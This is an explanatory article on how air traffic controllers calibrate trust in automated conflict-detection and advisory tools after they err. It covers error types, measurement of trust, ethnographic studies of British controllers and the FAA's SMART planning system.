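# Air traffic controllers' trust in automated advice after it has been wrong

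## What advice do machines give controllers, and how can it be wrong?

Air traffic controllers give pilots instructions that keep aircraft a safe distance apart, in the air and at airports. For decades, software has helped them do this. Some tools warn when two aircraft come too close, some predict problems many minutes ahead, and experimental ones suggest instructions to prevent those problems. All of these tools make mistakes. After seeing a tool fail, a controller has to decide how much to rely on it, and may miss an error by trusting it too much or ignore a correct warning by trusting it too little. Most research on this decision used older warning systems or simulated advisers, so it matters which tool an experiment used and what kind of error the tool made.

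### Keeping two aircraft apart

Air traffic services divide the sky into sectors, each with boundaries on the map and in height. In the United Kingdom, one person, the tactical controller, normally has charge of a sector at any time, according to an August 2026 article in Stuff by a University of Warwick professor who has observed and interviewed controllers at work. The tactical controller directs traffic by issuing clearances, such as a new heading, altitude or route. When an aircraft passes from one sector to the next, the controllers have to agree on the handover. In the United States, *Chapter 2. General Control*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration order that binds controllers, requires a controller to remove any potential conflict before transferring an aircraft, and to coordinate with neighbouring controllers before giving an instruction that affects their airspace.

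Controllers must keep aircraft at least a set distance apart, called the separation minimum. The magazine Flying summarises the American radar standards as 3 to 5 nautical miles sideways and 1,000 feet vertically (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres). The sideways minimum depends partly on distance from the radar. Around airports, the FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar* sets it at 3 miles for aircraft near the antenna and 5 miles for those 40 miles or more away. Either kind of spacing is enough, so one aircraft may fly directly above another if they are 1,000 feet apart. A conflict is a predicted loss of both kinds of spacing.

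Suppose two airliners cruise at 35,000 feet on tracks that cross at a right angle. Each flies at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute. The first is 80 miles from the crossing point and the second is 84. When the first reaches the point, the second still has 4 miles to go. A quarter of a minute later they are at their closest, 4/√2 or about 2.8 miles apart, well inside the 5-mile minimum. If nobody acts, they will lose separation in a little under ten minutes.

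A controller can find this conflict without software by comparing altitudes, routes and times, but this is hard work in a busy sector. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report on automation by an American expert panel, listed predicting complicated flight paths among controllers' weak points, along with noticing rare and unexpected events. After finding the conflict, the controller picks a solution. Turning the second aircraft would work if it reached the crossing about 7.1 miles behind the first (5 × √2), which adds roughly 3 miles of flying. Sending it down 1,000 feet would also work. Either choice has to keep the aircraft safely clear of all other traffic nearby. The controller then transmits the clearance, listens to the pilot read it back, and watches the radar to check that the aircraft complies.

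### The tools and how far ahead they look

The conflict alert is the tool that acts closest to the moment of danger. EUROCONTROL (2017), the European organisation for air navigation safety, describes it in its guidelines as separate alerting logic that catches what the controller has overlooked and gives up to two minutes' warning. For the imaginary pair, the alert would appear at the earliest when the aircraft were about 27 miles apart and closing at more than 11 miles a minute. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, cites a finding that it takes at least 20 seconds for a controller to recognise an alert, choose a response and pass it to the pilot, and for the pilot and aircraft to react. The pair would come nearly 4 miles closer in that time. A terrain warning, or minimum safe altitude warning, alerts the controller when an aircraft is about to come too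 near the ground or an obstacle.

EUROCONTROL calls these tools safety nets. Their only purpose is to increase safety, and planners must ignore them when calculating how much traffic a sector can take. The same guidelines put decision support tools in a separate class, because they are meant to improve the performance of the whole system, often including its capacity, and may change how the controller works. If controllers stop relying on a decision support tool, the sector may handle less traffic, since the extra capacity may depend on the tool's use, whereas in principle this should not happen with a safety net.

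The main decision support tool for conflicts is the conflict probe, which typically looks up to about 20 minutes ahead. According to the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, the American version, the En Route Decision Support Tool, uses each aircraft's current plan, forecast winds, the performance of the aircraft type and its radar track to predict its path, then compares the predicted paths. Under the FAA's definition, reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Conflict*, an alert is red if the predicted minimum separation is 5 miles or less and yellow if it is between 5 and about 12 miles. The pair above would get a red alert. The controller can also enter a possible solution as a trial plan, which the software checks for new conflicts before anyone speaks to the pilot.

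Controllers come up with trial plans themselves, whereas software generates resolution advisories. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, tested one such adviser with nine controllers in a one-hour simulation. The system in use at the time only displayed the aircraft in conflict. The adviser uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions over many rounds. Each candidate is a set of flight paths, some with an added turn and some unchanged. The algorithm scores a candidate on how long any conflicts last, how long the paths are and how many instructions the controller would have to give. It keeps mostly the best candidates, with some weaker ones to widen the search, then alters and recombines them and scores the results again.

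Arrival and departure sequencing tools manage the queue for the runway. They estimate when each flight will get there, set an order, and give the controller a target time for each aircraft at some point on its route. The controller can meet the target by changing the aircraft's speed or lengthening its path. Traffic-flow planning happens further ahead and determines how many aircraft head for a sector or an airport. Traffic managers use it, and may delay or reroute flights hours before any controller sees them.

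Most of the tools in daily use that directly affect separation are rule-based, meaning that engineers wrote their formulas and thresholds. Conflict alerts, terrain warnings, the American conflict probe and the established sequencing tools are all rule-based. Machine learning, in which software extracts its own patterns from past data, is much newer. In the United States, AI is in live use for planning through the FAA's SMART system. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes the system as planning hours to weeks ahead. Broderick's (2026) *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* reports that the agency had taken it nationwide by November 2026.

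Systems that learn from data are still at the research stage for tactical control. Project Bluebird, a collaboration of the British provider NATS with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing AI agents that would recommend clearances for the tactical controller to assess. It has trained models of aircraft movement on tens of thousands of observed flight behaviours. Hurter and colleagues also describe their adviser as AI, but it is a genetic algorithm, which searches for solutions that do well on criteria people wrote down and does not learn from past traffic. Results from controllers who worked with it may not carry over to a learned system, whose errors could be harder to anticipate.

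### Six ways to be wrong

A false alert warns of a loss of separation that would not have happened. EUROCONTROL uses the term only for alerts that do not correspond to a real situation, and gives radar reflections and split tracks as causes. A split track occurs when the system displays one aircraft as two, so the software can warn of a collision between the aircraft and its duplicate.

A nuisance alert is correct under the rules but of no use to the controller. Military aircraft in formation deliberately fly far closer together than the minimum separation, so software that treats them as ordinary traffic will flag them continuously. The guidelines therefore let controllers switch off alerts for individual flights, but this also removes the protection the alerts provide.

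A miss is a real conflict that triggers no warning. Some misses happen because the system can only issue alerts for aircraft whose transponders report their altitude. Others result from deliberate tuning. An alert set to fire early and at small risks catches more real conflicts but also produces more useless warnings. EUROCONTROL says engineers must strike a balance, so nobody should expect the tool to flag every relevant situation in good time. The absence of an alert is therefore not proof of safety.

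The remaining errors occur in advice that goes beyond a warning. An unsafe solution removes one danger but creates another. The software might suggest turning the second airliner behind the first and into the path of a third aircraft missing from its data. A controller who compares only the original pair would think the advice was sound.

A safe but poor solution keeps aircraft apart inefficiently. It might send one on a 30-mile detour where 3 miles would do, or require five instructions where one is enough. Hurter and colleagues built their display to show some conflict-free solutions that are less efficient than the algorithm's choice. Whether a solution is poor depends on the criteria used. Their algorithm minimises path length and the number of instructions, but a controller may care more about leaving room for a later arrival and could reject the software's first choice as poor.

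Finally, a tool can calculate correctly from outdated input. If the controller has told the second airliner by radio to descend but has not yet typed the new altitude into the system, the probe keeps showing a red alert for a conflict that the controller has already solved. The FAA requires controllers to make their entries promptly. When current wind forecasts are unavailable or the link to a neighbouring centre fails, it tells them to keep using the probe while recognising that the alerts may be affected. The FAA's *Section 6. En Route Decision Support Tool (EDST)* also sets out a chain of notification, from the national operations manager down to the supervisors, for equipment faults that may corrupt the alert data. In the meantime, the controller decides how much to discount the alerts.

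Controllers can notice some of these errors more easily than others. A false alert becomes obvious within minutes, when nothing happens. A missed conflict may go unnoticed unless the controller or a pilot spots the other aircraft. Controllers may never learn that a solution was poor, because nobody flies the alternative.

### Why prediction fails

Some false alerts come from errors in the wind forecast. If the second aircraft in the crossing pair meets a headwind 18 knots stronger than forecast, while the first gets the wind the software assumed, the second falls about 3 miles further behind over ten minutes. The two then pass just over 5 miles apart without intervention, so the red alert is false. Over two minutes, the same error moves the aircraft by only 0.6 miles. A long look-ahead gives controllers time to choose a gentle solution, but it also lets small errors grow.

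The larger source of error is that the software may not know what the pilot intends to do. Radar shows where an aircraft is and how fast it is moving, and the software extrapolates the rest. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute through 32,000 feet while another passes overhead at 35,000. A straight projection shows the first reaching the second's altitude in 90 seconds, so the alert goes off. But the controller has cleared the climb only to 34,000 feet, and the pilot will level off there. If the software receives the cleared altitude, it won't give this useless alert.

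That repair can fail if the pilot mishears the clearance and keeps climbing, because software that relies on the cleared altitude may not warn the controller. EUROCONTROL recommends also using the altitude the crew has selected on the autopilot, which modern transponders can transmit. This would reveal a wrongly selected altitude before the aircraft reached it. According to the guidelines, the warning time may still be too short if an aircraft manoeuvres suddenly.

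The problem gets worse around airports, since aircraft there turn, climb and descend more often and the minimum separation between them is smaller. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, says conflict alerts need specific tuning for such airspace.

Controllers' intentions can reach the software late or in a misleading form. *Section 1. ERAM*, a copy of the American rules for the probe, notes that the "current plan" may contain clearances the controller has not yet issued, so the probe may be calculating a path that the pilot has not been told to fly. If a controller tells a pilot to turn left 20 degrees and gives no end point, the software cannot calculate when the aircraft will turn back. The FAA asks controllers, when workload permits, to prefer "closed loop" clearances, which include the point where the aircraft rejoins its route. Its stated reason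 is better scheduling of traffic by time, but a known end point should help any tool that projects the path.

Even when a clearance is recorded perfectly, the aircraft may not follow it. The National Research Council pointed out that a pilot may be unable to comply or may follow the instruction wrongly. Its panel concluded that tasks with this much uncertainty should stay at the lower levels of automation, where a computer may suggest an action but a person decides. A better trajectory model would reduce the wind errors, but it would help much less when a pilot changes course around a thunderstorm that the software has no data on.

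### Who answers for the result

The controller decides how to respond to an alert. The FAA puts separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts to pilots ahead of every other duty, and controllers must issue a safety alert when they judge that an aircraft is dangerously close to something. They may not assume that a colleague responsible for the aircraft has noticed the danger. When a conflict alert appears, the FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar* requires the controller to evaluate the reason without delay and take appropriate action, and EUROCONTROL's guidelines require nearly the same. Neither document requires the controller to obey the alert. The FAA also forbids controllers to use a conflict probe's predicted positions in place of radar positions.

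One machine, the collision-avoidance system carried on airliners, overrides the controller. It gives commands directly to pilots, and these are confusingly also called resolution advisories. Once a pilot reports following one, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path.

Controllers are responsible for separation, but they are not free to ignore the software. The FAA wants them to use automation procedures rather than manual ones when workload, communications and equipment allow. If a pilot's request produces a trial plan without alerts, controllers should make every effort to grant it, unless the change would harm another sector. In some oceanic airspace, controllers must assume that the probe's separation calculations are accurate and must use its results to apply separation minima. Over land, with radar, an American controller is expected to use the probe, judge each of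 its alerts, and answer for the separation if that judgement is wrong.

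## What is well-calibrated trust, and how is it measured?

Controllers' trust in an automated tool is well calibrated when they expect its alerts and advisories to be right about as often as they actually are. Researchers cannot observe this expectation directly, so they ask people about it or infer it from people's behavior, and the results of the two methods often differ.

### Trust and the behaviour it leads to

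In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines. Most later work starts from their definition of trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person relying on that help is vulnerable, meaning they stand to lose something if it fails. A controller needs to trust a conflict probe to skip a search for conflicts because the probe shows none, but not to look at it after solving the conflict.

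Trust can be seen as one link in a chain. Beliefs about a tool shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the tool, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides what people do with a tool but doesn't fully determine it, because circumstances often get in the way. For example, a controller may trust a conflict probe's trial plans but have no time to enter one.

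Trust can rest on beliefs about how well a tool has worked (its performance), how it works (its process) or why its designers built it (its purpose). A controller might trust a conflict probe because of its record, or because comparing predicted flight paths seems a sound method. Lee and See report that trust based on only one of these kinds of belief tends to be fragile.

"Reliance" can mean any dependence on a machine, but for alerts, Meyer distinguishes compliance from a narrower kind of reliance. Compliance means acting when an alert appears. Reliance in the narrow sense means not checking for oneself when no alert appears. A controller can do a lot of one and little of the other. According to Patton's *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), false alerts mainly weaken compliance, while misses mainly weaken reliance.

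### Too much trust and too little

Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the tool can do, and it can lead to misuse, where people depend on a tool when they shouldn't. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Under-trust can lead to disuse, where people reject a tool that would have helped. Some paper mill operators refused to use automated controls and lost much of their benefit. In air traffic control, misuse would include accepting a recommended turn that sends an aircraft into the path of a third one, and disuse would include ignoring a true conflict alert.

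Evidence that a controller's trust is miscalibrated has to come from a pattern over many decisions, not a single mistake. If a tool is right 99 times in 100 and a full check takes a minute that the controller needs for other aircraft, even a controller with perfectly calibrated trust may sometimes accept bad advice. Lee and See make the same point about monitoring, where it can be reasonable to depend on an imperfect machine while knowing that some outcomes will be wrong.

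### Confidence in one's own skill

Whether people use a tool also depends on how well they think they would do without it. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators could run three systems by hand or leave them on automatic. The operators repeatedly rated their trust in the automatic systems and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model using these ratings and each operator's general leaning towards manual or automatic control explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in automation use.

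The simplest version of the idea is trust minus self-confidence. Suppose one controller expects a tool to be right 90% of the time and herself 95%, while a colleague expects 80% from the tool and 70% from himself. The colleague trusts the tool less but has more reason to use it. Patton found that this difference predicted how much people used an automated aid in laboratory tasks that involved managing a warehouse and identifying hostile ships. They used it more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower.

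Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people were more confident in themselves than in an automated aid that reproduced their own behaviour and was as accurate as they were. They also cite a study of a navigation aid that made errors, in which trust and use fell further among drivers in a city they knew than among those in an unfamiliar one. If that carries over to air traffic control, experienced controllers working a sector they know well would be the quickest to drop a faulty tool. None of these participants were controllers, though, and few had comparable training for the task.

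### Why one overall level is not enough

A hypothetical tool issues 1,000 resolution advisories. Of the 800 for aircraft in level flight, 792 are right. Of the 200 for climbing aircraft, 158 are right.

| Traffic | Advisories | Right | Wrong | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 800 | 792 | 8 | 99% |
| Climbing | 200 | 158 | 42 | 79% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

A controller who expects the tool to be right 95% of the time for all traffic is correct about its overall accuracy. But the controller over-trusts it by 16 points for climbing traffic, where 42 of the 50 errors occur, and under-trusts it by 4 points for level traffic. Weighted by the number of advisories, the two mistakes cancel out, so a test of average trust would find no problem.

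Lee and See use two further terms for what this controller's trust lacks. Resolution is how finely trust tracks changes in reliability. If the controller lowered their expectation to 93% for climbing traffic, a 20-point drop in reliability would produce only a 2-point drop in trust, which is poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust differs between parts of a tool, or between situations and moments. The controller's trust has no specificity because they expect 95% everywhere.

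The difference can affect decisions. Suppose the controller, working alone, would find the right answer 90% of the time for both kinds of traffic. Over 1,000 decisions, following the tool everywhere gives 950 right decisions, and ignoring it gives 900. Following it for level traffic and working alone for climbing traffic gives 792 right decisions for level traffic and 180 for climbing traffic, or 972 in total. A controller with one overall level of trust would compare the tool's 95% with their own 90% and follow the tool everywhere, getting 22 fewer decisions right.

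The overall figure also depends on the traffic. If the same tool were used in a sector near an airport where half the advisories concerned climbing aircraft, its reliability would fall to 89% without any change to the software. A controller who kept using the old figure would then overestimate the tool's reliability even on average.

There is some evidence that people can lose trust in one automated system without losing trust in others. Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic system lowered operators' trust in that system but not in similar, independent ones in the same plant. The climbing-traffic problem is probably harder because the good and bad advice comes from one tool and looks the same on the screen, so the controller has to notice which kind of traffic the tool fails on.

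### Asking controllers

Questionnaires are the most direct measure of trust. The best documented one for controllers is EUROCONTROL's SATI, which Goillau, Kelly and colleagues developed for use in simulations (*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, 2003). Controllers rate their overall trust before and after a session, then rate qualities such as reliability, accuracy and understanding. The team tried early versions on four Irish and Romanian controllers, then on twenty from Scandinavia and Germany.

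The controllers objected to the central question, saying that they either trusted a tool or did not, so a trust level of 57% meant nothing to them. Their confidence in a tool, however, came in degrees and depended on the situation. In a follow-up questionnaire, 78% of the larger group agreed with this view of trust, and 78% agreed with this view of confidence. Goillau and colleagues concluded that controllers use "confidence" for what researchers call "trust". If so, the disagreement is largely about wording, and a questionnaire can ask controllers about their confidence instead. But part of it is substantive, because the controllers tied trust to use. They would not use a tool they did not trust, and would use a trusted one only when they were confident enough in it for the case at hand.

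When the questionnaire asked for the minimum level of trust needed to use a tool, 56% of respondents said there was one and put it between 99.95% and 100%. Taken literally, that allows at most one error in 2,000. Neville Moray, who had supervised Lee's thesis and advised on the questionnaire, suggested asking controllers how many failures they had seen recently, to find out whether such figures came from experience or wishful thinking.

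The trials also showed that a trust score can easily reflect something other than the tool being tested. Technical faults had plagued the second simulation in the preceding week, and trust scores were low. Those scores may have reflected the simulator as much as the conflict probe under test. The controllers warned that people asked about a whole system will rate it at the level of its least trusted part, and Goillau and colleagues recommended separate ratings for each tool. Nobody had yet compared the scores with traffic handled or with use of the tools. EUROCONTROL revised the questionnaire in 2007.

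Even so, *Adapting a Human – Automation Trust Scale to an Air Traffic Management Environment* (2014) described the field as lacking a validated scale for controllers, and set out to adapt a general one. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found that the general trust scales they compared measure two different things, so scores from experiments that used different scales may not be comparable.

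A trust score of 5 out of 7 also can't be compared directly with a reliability of 79%, because the two are on different scales. To measure calibration, the researcher has to ask something like "Out of 100 advisories for climbing traffic, how many would be right?" and then ask the same question about level traffic.

### Watching what people do

Behaviour is easier to record than attitudes, and computers can log it without interrupting anyone. The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of advisories that a controller follows. Patton's review suggests that researchers shouldn't use such figures as a stand-in for trust, though they often do. She averaged the published correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of automation. The average was 0.15 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in use. Individual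 results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Patton and Wickens (2024) conclude in the journal version, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

Lee's model explained most of the variation in use, but it followed the same operators from trial to trial and included their self-confidence and personal leanings. Patton's average compares different people, which may be why the two results seem to conflict. Someone whose rating falls from 80 to 60 may well use a tool less than before, while a colleague who has always rated it 60 uses it constantly. Trust ratings are probably more useful for tracking changes in one controller than for ranking several.

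Controllers may also make little use of a tool for reasons unrelated to trust. In EUROCONTROL's second simulation, some controllers ignored the conflict probe because they doubted its reliability, and others because they saw no practical use for it. A log of tool use would look the same for both groups.

Response time can also be used to measure trust. People tend to respond to warnings more slowly after false alarms, and Lee and See cite an experiment in which a rumour understating the false alarm rate counteracted the slowing. That suggests response time reflects what people believe about a tool, as a measure of trust should. But a controller may also answer slowly because the traffic is complicated or a pilot is on the radio, so response times are only comparable between similar conflicts at similar workloads.

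Eye trackers can record how often a controller looks at the radar data behind an advisory. Lee found that operators monitored automation more when they did not trust it. Patton's average for eye movements was −0.31, a stronger link than for use, but it rests on very few results, and the largest comes from a study of six people. Workload can also make people look less without trusting more. Patton describes two experiments in which people looked less at the automated task as they got busier. Their trust stayed the same in one and fell in the other.

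### Counting both kinds of mistake

None of these behavioural measures shows whether the controller followed the right advice. Three hypothetical controllers each receive the 1,000 advisories from the earlier example, 50 of which are wrong.

| Controller | Accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the 50 wrong advisories | 950 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 50 right advisories and accepts the rest | 950 | 50 | 50 |
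| Rejects every second advisory for climbing traffic | 900 | 29 | 79 |

The first two controllers both accept 95% of the tool's advice, which equals its reliability, but one makes no mistakes and the other makes 100, accepting every piece of wrong advice. An acceptance rate is therefore no evidence of calibration, whether or not it matches the tool's reliability. Patton makes a similar observation about real experiments, in which people with an automated aid often do worse than the aid would alone because they fail to recognise when it is right.

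The third controller knows where the tool is weak but not which advisories are wrong, so rejecting half of them at random catches 21 of the 42 bad ones but also rejects 79 good ones. A well-calibrated controller can know when to check, but finding the error takes verification, such as looking at the climbing aircraft's cleared altitude.

Separate counts of wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected are the most informative behavioural measure, but they are hard to collect because someone has to judge which advisories were right, which is not always clear when a solution is safe but inefficient. The two mistakes also differ in seriousness. A controller who rejects safe advice and solves the conflict another way may lose only a little time, whereas accepting unsafe advice can put two aircraft too close together.

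Errors are also rare. A session with 40 advisories from a tool that is 95% reliable would contain about two wrong ones. At the 99.95% reliability some controllers demanded, an experimenter would need about 20,000 advisories to see ten errors. Experimenters can make the tool fail far more often than a real one would, but participants who notice may trust it less than they would trust the real one.

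## How do controllers come to trust or distrust a new tool?

A participant in an experiment may use an automated adviser for an hour, but working controllers keep the same tool for years, watch it fail in ordinary traffic, and hear from colleagues about failures they did not see. Many also form an opinion of a new tool before they use it, based on what they hear from managers, the union or the news. Researchers have studied this gradual learning by observing controllers at work. Early opinions are harder to study, but the arguments that followed the FAA's introduction of its SMART planning system in the autumn of 2026 show some of what shapes them.

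### Two British operations rooms

Rob Procter of the University of Warwick and Mark Rouncefield of the University of Siegen use ethnography, which means watching people do their normal work and talking to them about it instead of setting them tasks. In *Trustworthy AI* (2025), they report observations from two British operations rooms and from simulator sessions for trainees. They also held discussions, lasting an hour on average, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college, and looked for recurring themes in the transcripts.

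The research is part of Project Bluebird, so its eventual purpose is to learn what controllers would need from the project's AI agents. But the findings describe trust in the conventional tools in the operations rooms, mainly software that warns of predicted conflicts.

Procter and Rouncefield know of only one earlier study of this kind in British air traffic control, from the early 1990s. Controllers then worked mainly with radar and paper strips showing each flight's details, and trust in technology did not come up as a significant issue. Three decades later, controllers could not manage current traffic without tools that support their decisions.

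### Trust contours

The main idea to come out of the visits is the "trust contour". Like the ground on a contour map, a controller's trust in a single tool is high in some places and low in others, depending on the situation, and the controller redraws the contours with experience. Lee and See call this specificity. With the hypothetical tool that was weak on climbing traffic, a controller with accurate contours would take the advice for level aircraft and check the rest carefully.

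Two of the controllers gave rough estimates of how often a tool was right. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts it flagged were never conflicts, so the skill was in weeding out the false ones. Another said that 90% of what the tool did was "spot on" and that the exceptions were situations where it had caught the controller out before.

Both estimates could describe the same software. Suppose a probe examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft and flags 200, of which 100 are real conflicts, and none of the other 800 pairs are in conflict. It is then right about 900 pairs, or 90%, although half its warnings are false. A controller judging all its results would give the higher figure, and one judging only its warnings would give the lower. The two controllers may also have had different tools in mind. Procter and Rouncefield leave the tools' names out of the quotations, and the controller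 who complained about spurious conflicts spoke in the past tense.

A reliability of 90% is far below the 99.95% or more that many controllers demanded in EUROCONTROL's questionnaire trials. Controllers' ability to recognise the cases where a tool is likely to be wrong may explain part of the gap. If a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 95 of them fall within 150 cases that a controller recognises as doubtful, the controller can check those 150 by other means. The tool makes only 5 errors in the other 850, so it is 99.4% reliable there.

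Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool could be useful in air traffic control without being perfectly dependable, as long as controllers can recognise where it is weak. This is reasonable, but it requires the errors to occur in situations that a person can recognise at a glance, such as a climb or a late clearance. A rule written by an engineer tends to fail in the same way each time, whereas a system that has learned from data might fail in cases that look to a controller just like the ones it handles well. Procter and Rouncefield see this difficulty, and want the behaviour of AI agents to be transparent enough for controllers to learn its patterns.

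### How controllers learn where a tool is weak

*Trust & Air Traffic Control*, a short follow-up by Procter and Rouncefield (November 2026), lists the resources controllers use to build up this knowledge, though a full account is still in preparation. One is experience, their own or a colleague's, of "edge cases" in which they should check what the tool shows.

Controllers also judge a tool by what they know about how it works. In upper airspace, the conflict detection function works from the clearances that controllers have issued. A controller who knows this can expect errors when a clearance has not yet been typed in, even without having seen the tool fail that way. This knowledge matters most when a tool is new and has no record. Once it has one, trust rests on two of Lee and See's three bases, the tool's record and how it works, and should be less fragile.

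When in doubt, controllers question the tool further and compare its output with that of the other tools on their desk. They are also trained never to rely solely on tools when making a decision. Because some checking is part of the job from the first day, a controller who checks an advisory has not necessarily lost trust in the software. This makes it harder to tell, in later experiments, whether extra checking is a reaction to an error or an old habit.

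Controllers do much of this learning together. British controllers work in watches, groups of controllers, assistants and engineers who follow the same shift pattern and so get to know each other well. One controller described watching which levels and shortcuts colleagues used and then talking with them about why. Another said that different watches had always used the same equipment in slightly different ways. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, cited by Procter and Rouncefield, also found in her study of American controllers that watches had distinctive cultures and used their tools differently.

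An error may change the trust of people who never saw it. A controller might avoid one function of a tool for years because it once embarrassed a colleague. Controllers on the same watch could also spread a mistaken belief, such as that a fault persists after engineers have fixed it. The rumour experiment that Lee and See cite shows that hearsay can have such effects, at least in a laboratory. Experiments that test each participant alone with a simulated adviser miss these effects.

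Trust between controllers develops in much the same way. When controllers know a colleague's style, they rely more on unspoken agreements and on shortcuts that get aircraft through faster with less fuel. When a colleague is newly qualified, they work more formally and spell out their intentions, because their trust is in the institution's training and testing. Controllers using a new tool are in a similar position and have to rely on the institution's judgment until they have some experience with the tool.

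### What the visits leave open

Nobody in this research counted how often a tool was right. The figures of 90% and one half are impressions, and memory probably distorts them, since controllers are more likely to remember an error that caused trouble than many uneventful successes. Their estimates would also leave out conflicts that the software missed but that resolved themselves. The observations therefore show that controllers have trust contours, but not that those contours match how reliable the tools are.

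To measure how well controllers weed out spurious warnings, researchers would need to know how many of the discarded warnings were genuine. Procter and Rouncefield point out that air traffic control is safe although the tools are not completely dependable, and they credit controllers' ability to tell good output from bad. That ability surely helps, but colleagues, the last-minute conflict alert and the collision-avoidance system in the cockpit would also catch some of the mistakes of a controller who trusted a tool too much. A good safety record is therefore weak evidence that controllers trust their tools the right amount.

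The 12 controllers talked about tools already in daily use. Seeing trust form would require interviewing them before a tool arrived and again a year later. Nobody did this, or compared the traffic handled by controllers who trusted a tool more with that handled by those who trusted it less. The visits are most useful for showing habits that a laboratory would miss, such as learning from the watch.

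### Opinions formed before use

Before they have used a tool, controllers can judge it by its reputation, what their training covered, and whether other controllers helped design it. They can also consider how it will affect their work, so a controller may believe that a tool is usually right and still not want it.

In *Tipping Point* (2012), a study of working controllers' attitudes to automation, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson argued that acceptance falls once the decision moves from the controller to the software. On that account, controllers could welcome a conflict probe or a list of suggested headings but reject a system that chose a heading and sent it, even if its headings were just as good.

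Procter and Rouncefield describe two ways of bringing AI agents into the operations room. In one, the agent recommends actions and the controller accepts or rejects them. In the other, the agent controls the sector and the controller supervises, stepping in when a proposed action seems wrong. Several studies have warned that controllers who supervise in this way would lose their skills. British controllers must already spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their qualification. Controllers who expect to get worse at the job, yet still have to take over when the agent fails, have a reason to resist supervising it. Making the agent more accurate would only partly remove that reason. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and continued hands-on controlling as possible remedies.

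In WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the retired FAA controller Dave Riley called the agency's new AI system "another tool in the toolbox". He was not worried about it going rogue, because human controllers would still keep aircraft apart. His reason concerned who makes the decisions rather than how accurate the software is, though he is only one person and no longer works in a control room.

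### SMART and the people who review its advice

Riley was discussing the Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), which the FAA began using around Washington on 21 September 2026. SMART advises traffic managers, not controllers who are separating aircraft, a distinction Phillip Buckendorf also drew in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). Buckendorf heads Air Space Intelligence, the Boston company that built SMART and had previously made a similar product for airline dispatchers. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend routes and schedules that avoid it.

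The FAA's wording is easy to misread. In its June contract announcement, the agency wrote that the software would "identify potential conflicts before they occur", which might also describe a conflict probe. The agency apparently meant clashes between plans. *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, an FAA fact sheet, describes how airlines and the agency plan from different data, so "operational conflicts" come to light only when flights are at the gate, taxiing or in the air. A controller who knew of SMART only through headlines about AI in air traffic control could easily think it would propose clearances.

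Several people handle a recommendation before it affects a flight. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and forward recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends them to individual air traffic facilities, where local management decides whether to use them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution adds that airlines receive the suggested reroute and may accept or decline it. The newspaper says local controllers accept suggestions at the facility, but the FAA says local leadership makes that choice. The difference matters for trust because, if managers decide, a controller would normally see only a flight arriving by another route and would have little chance to learn which recommendations were good.

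The FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres on 10 November. By then, according to the agency, 180 flights had taken new routes with the system's help, and each had saved about 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel on average. Those savings are estimates, because nobody flew the original routes. The 180 flights amount to fewer than four a day since the launch, so most of the people affected by the expansion probably had little direct experience of the system.

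The only published acceptance figure comes from Delta Air Lines, which told the Atlanta newspaper that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86%. Delta also said that 29 of its flights had accepted reroutes around weather there on 4 November, but it is unclear from the newspaper's article whether the 50 of 58 figure is for the same day.

The 86% does not measure controllers' trust, because managers made the decisions and saw only the recommendations that specialists had forwarded. If the specialists had dropped 42 weak suggestions before forwarding those 58, the facilities would have accepted half of the software's output. Delta did not explain the eight refusals or report whether the 50 accepted recommendations turned out well. The company also supports the project. A poor reroute around a storm mostly wastes time and fuel, so managers can accept a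 doubtful one more readily than a controller can accept a doubtful turn with another aircraft 10 miles away.

### Who had a say, and who got training

Ed Bastian, Delta's chief executive, said his company was "actively engaged in the development process" for SMART, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. But the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had not taken part in the design, testing or implementation and so could not speak to the system's effect on the workforce. It did not call the software unreliable. A longer version of the union's statement, printed in the Atlanta newspaper, added that new technology should complement controllers' experience and judgement and not replace them.

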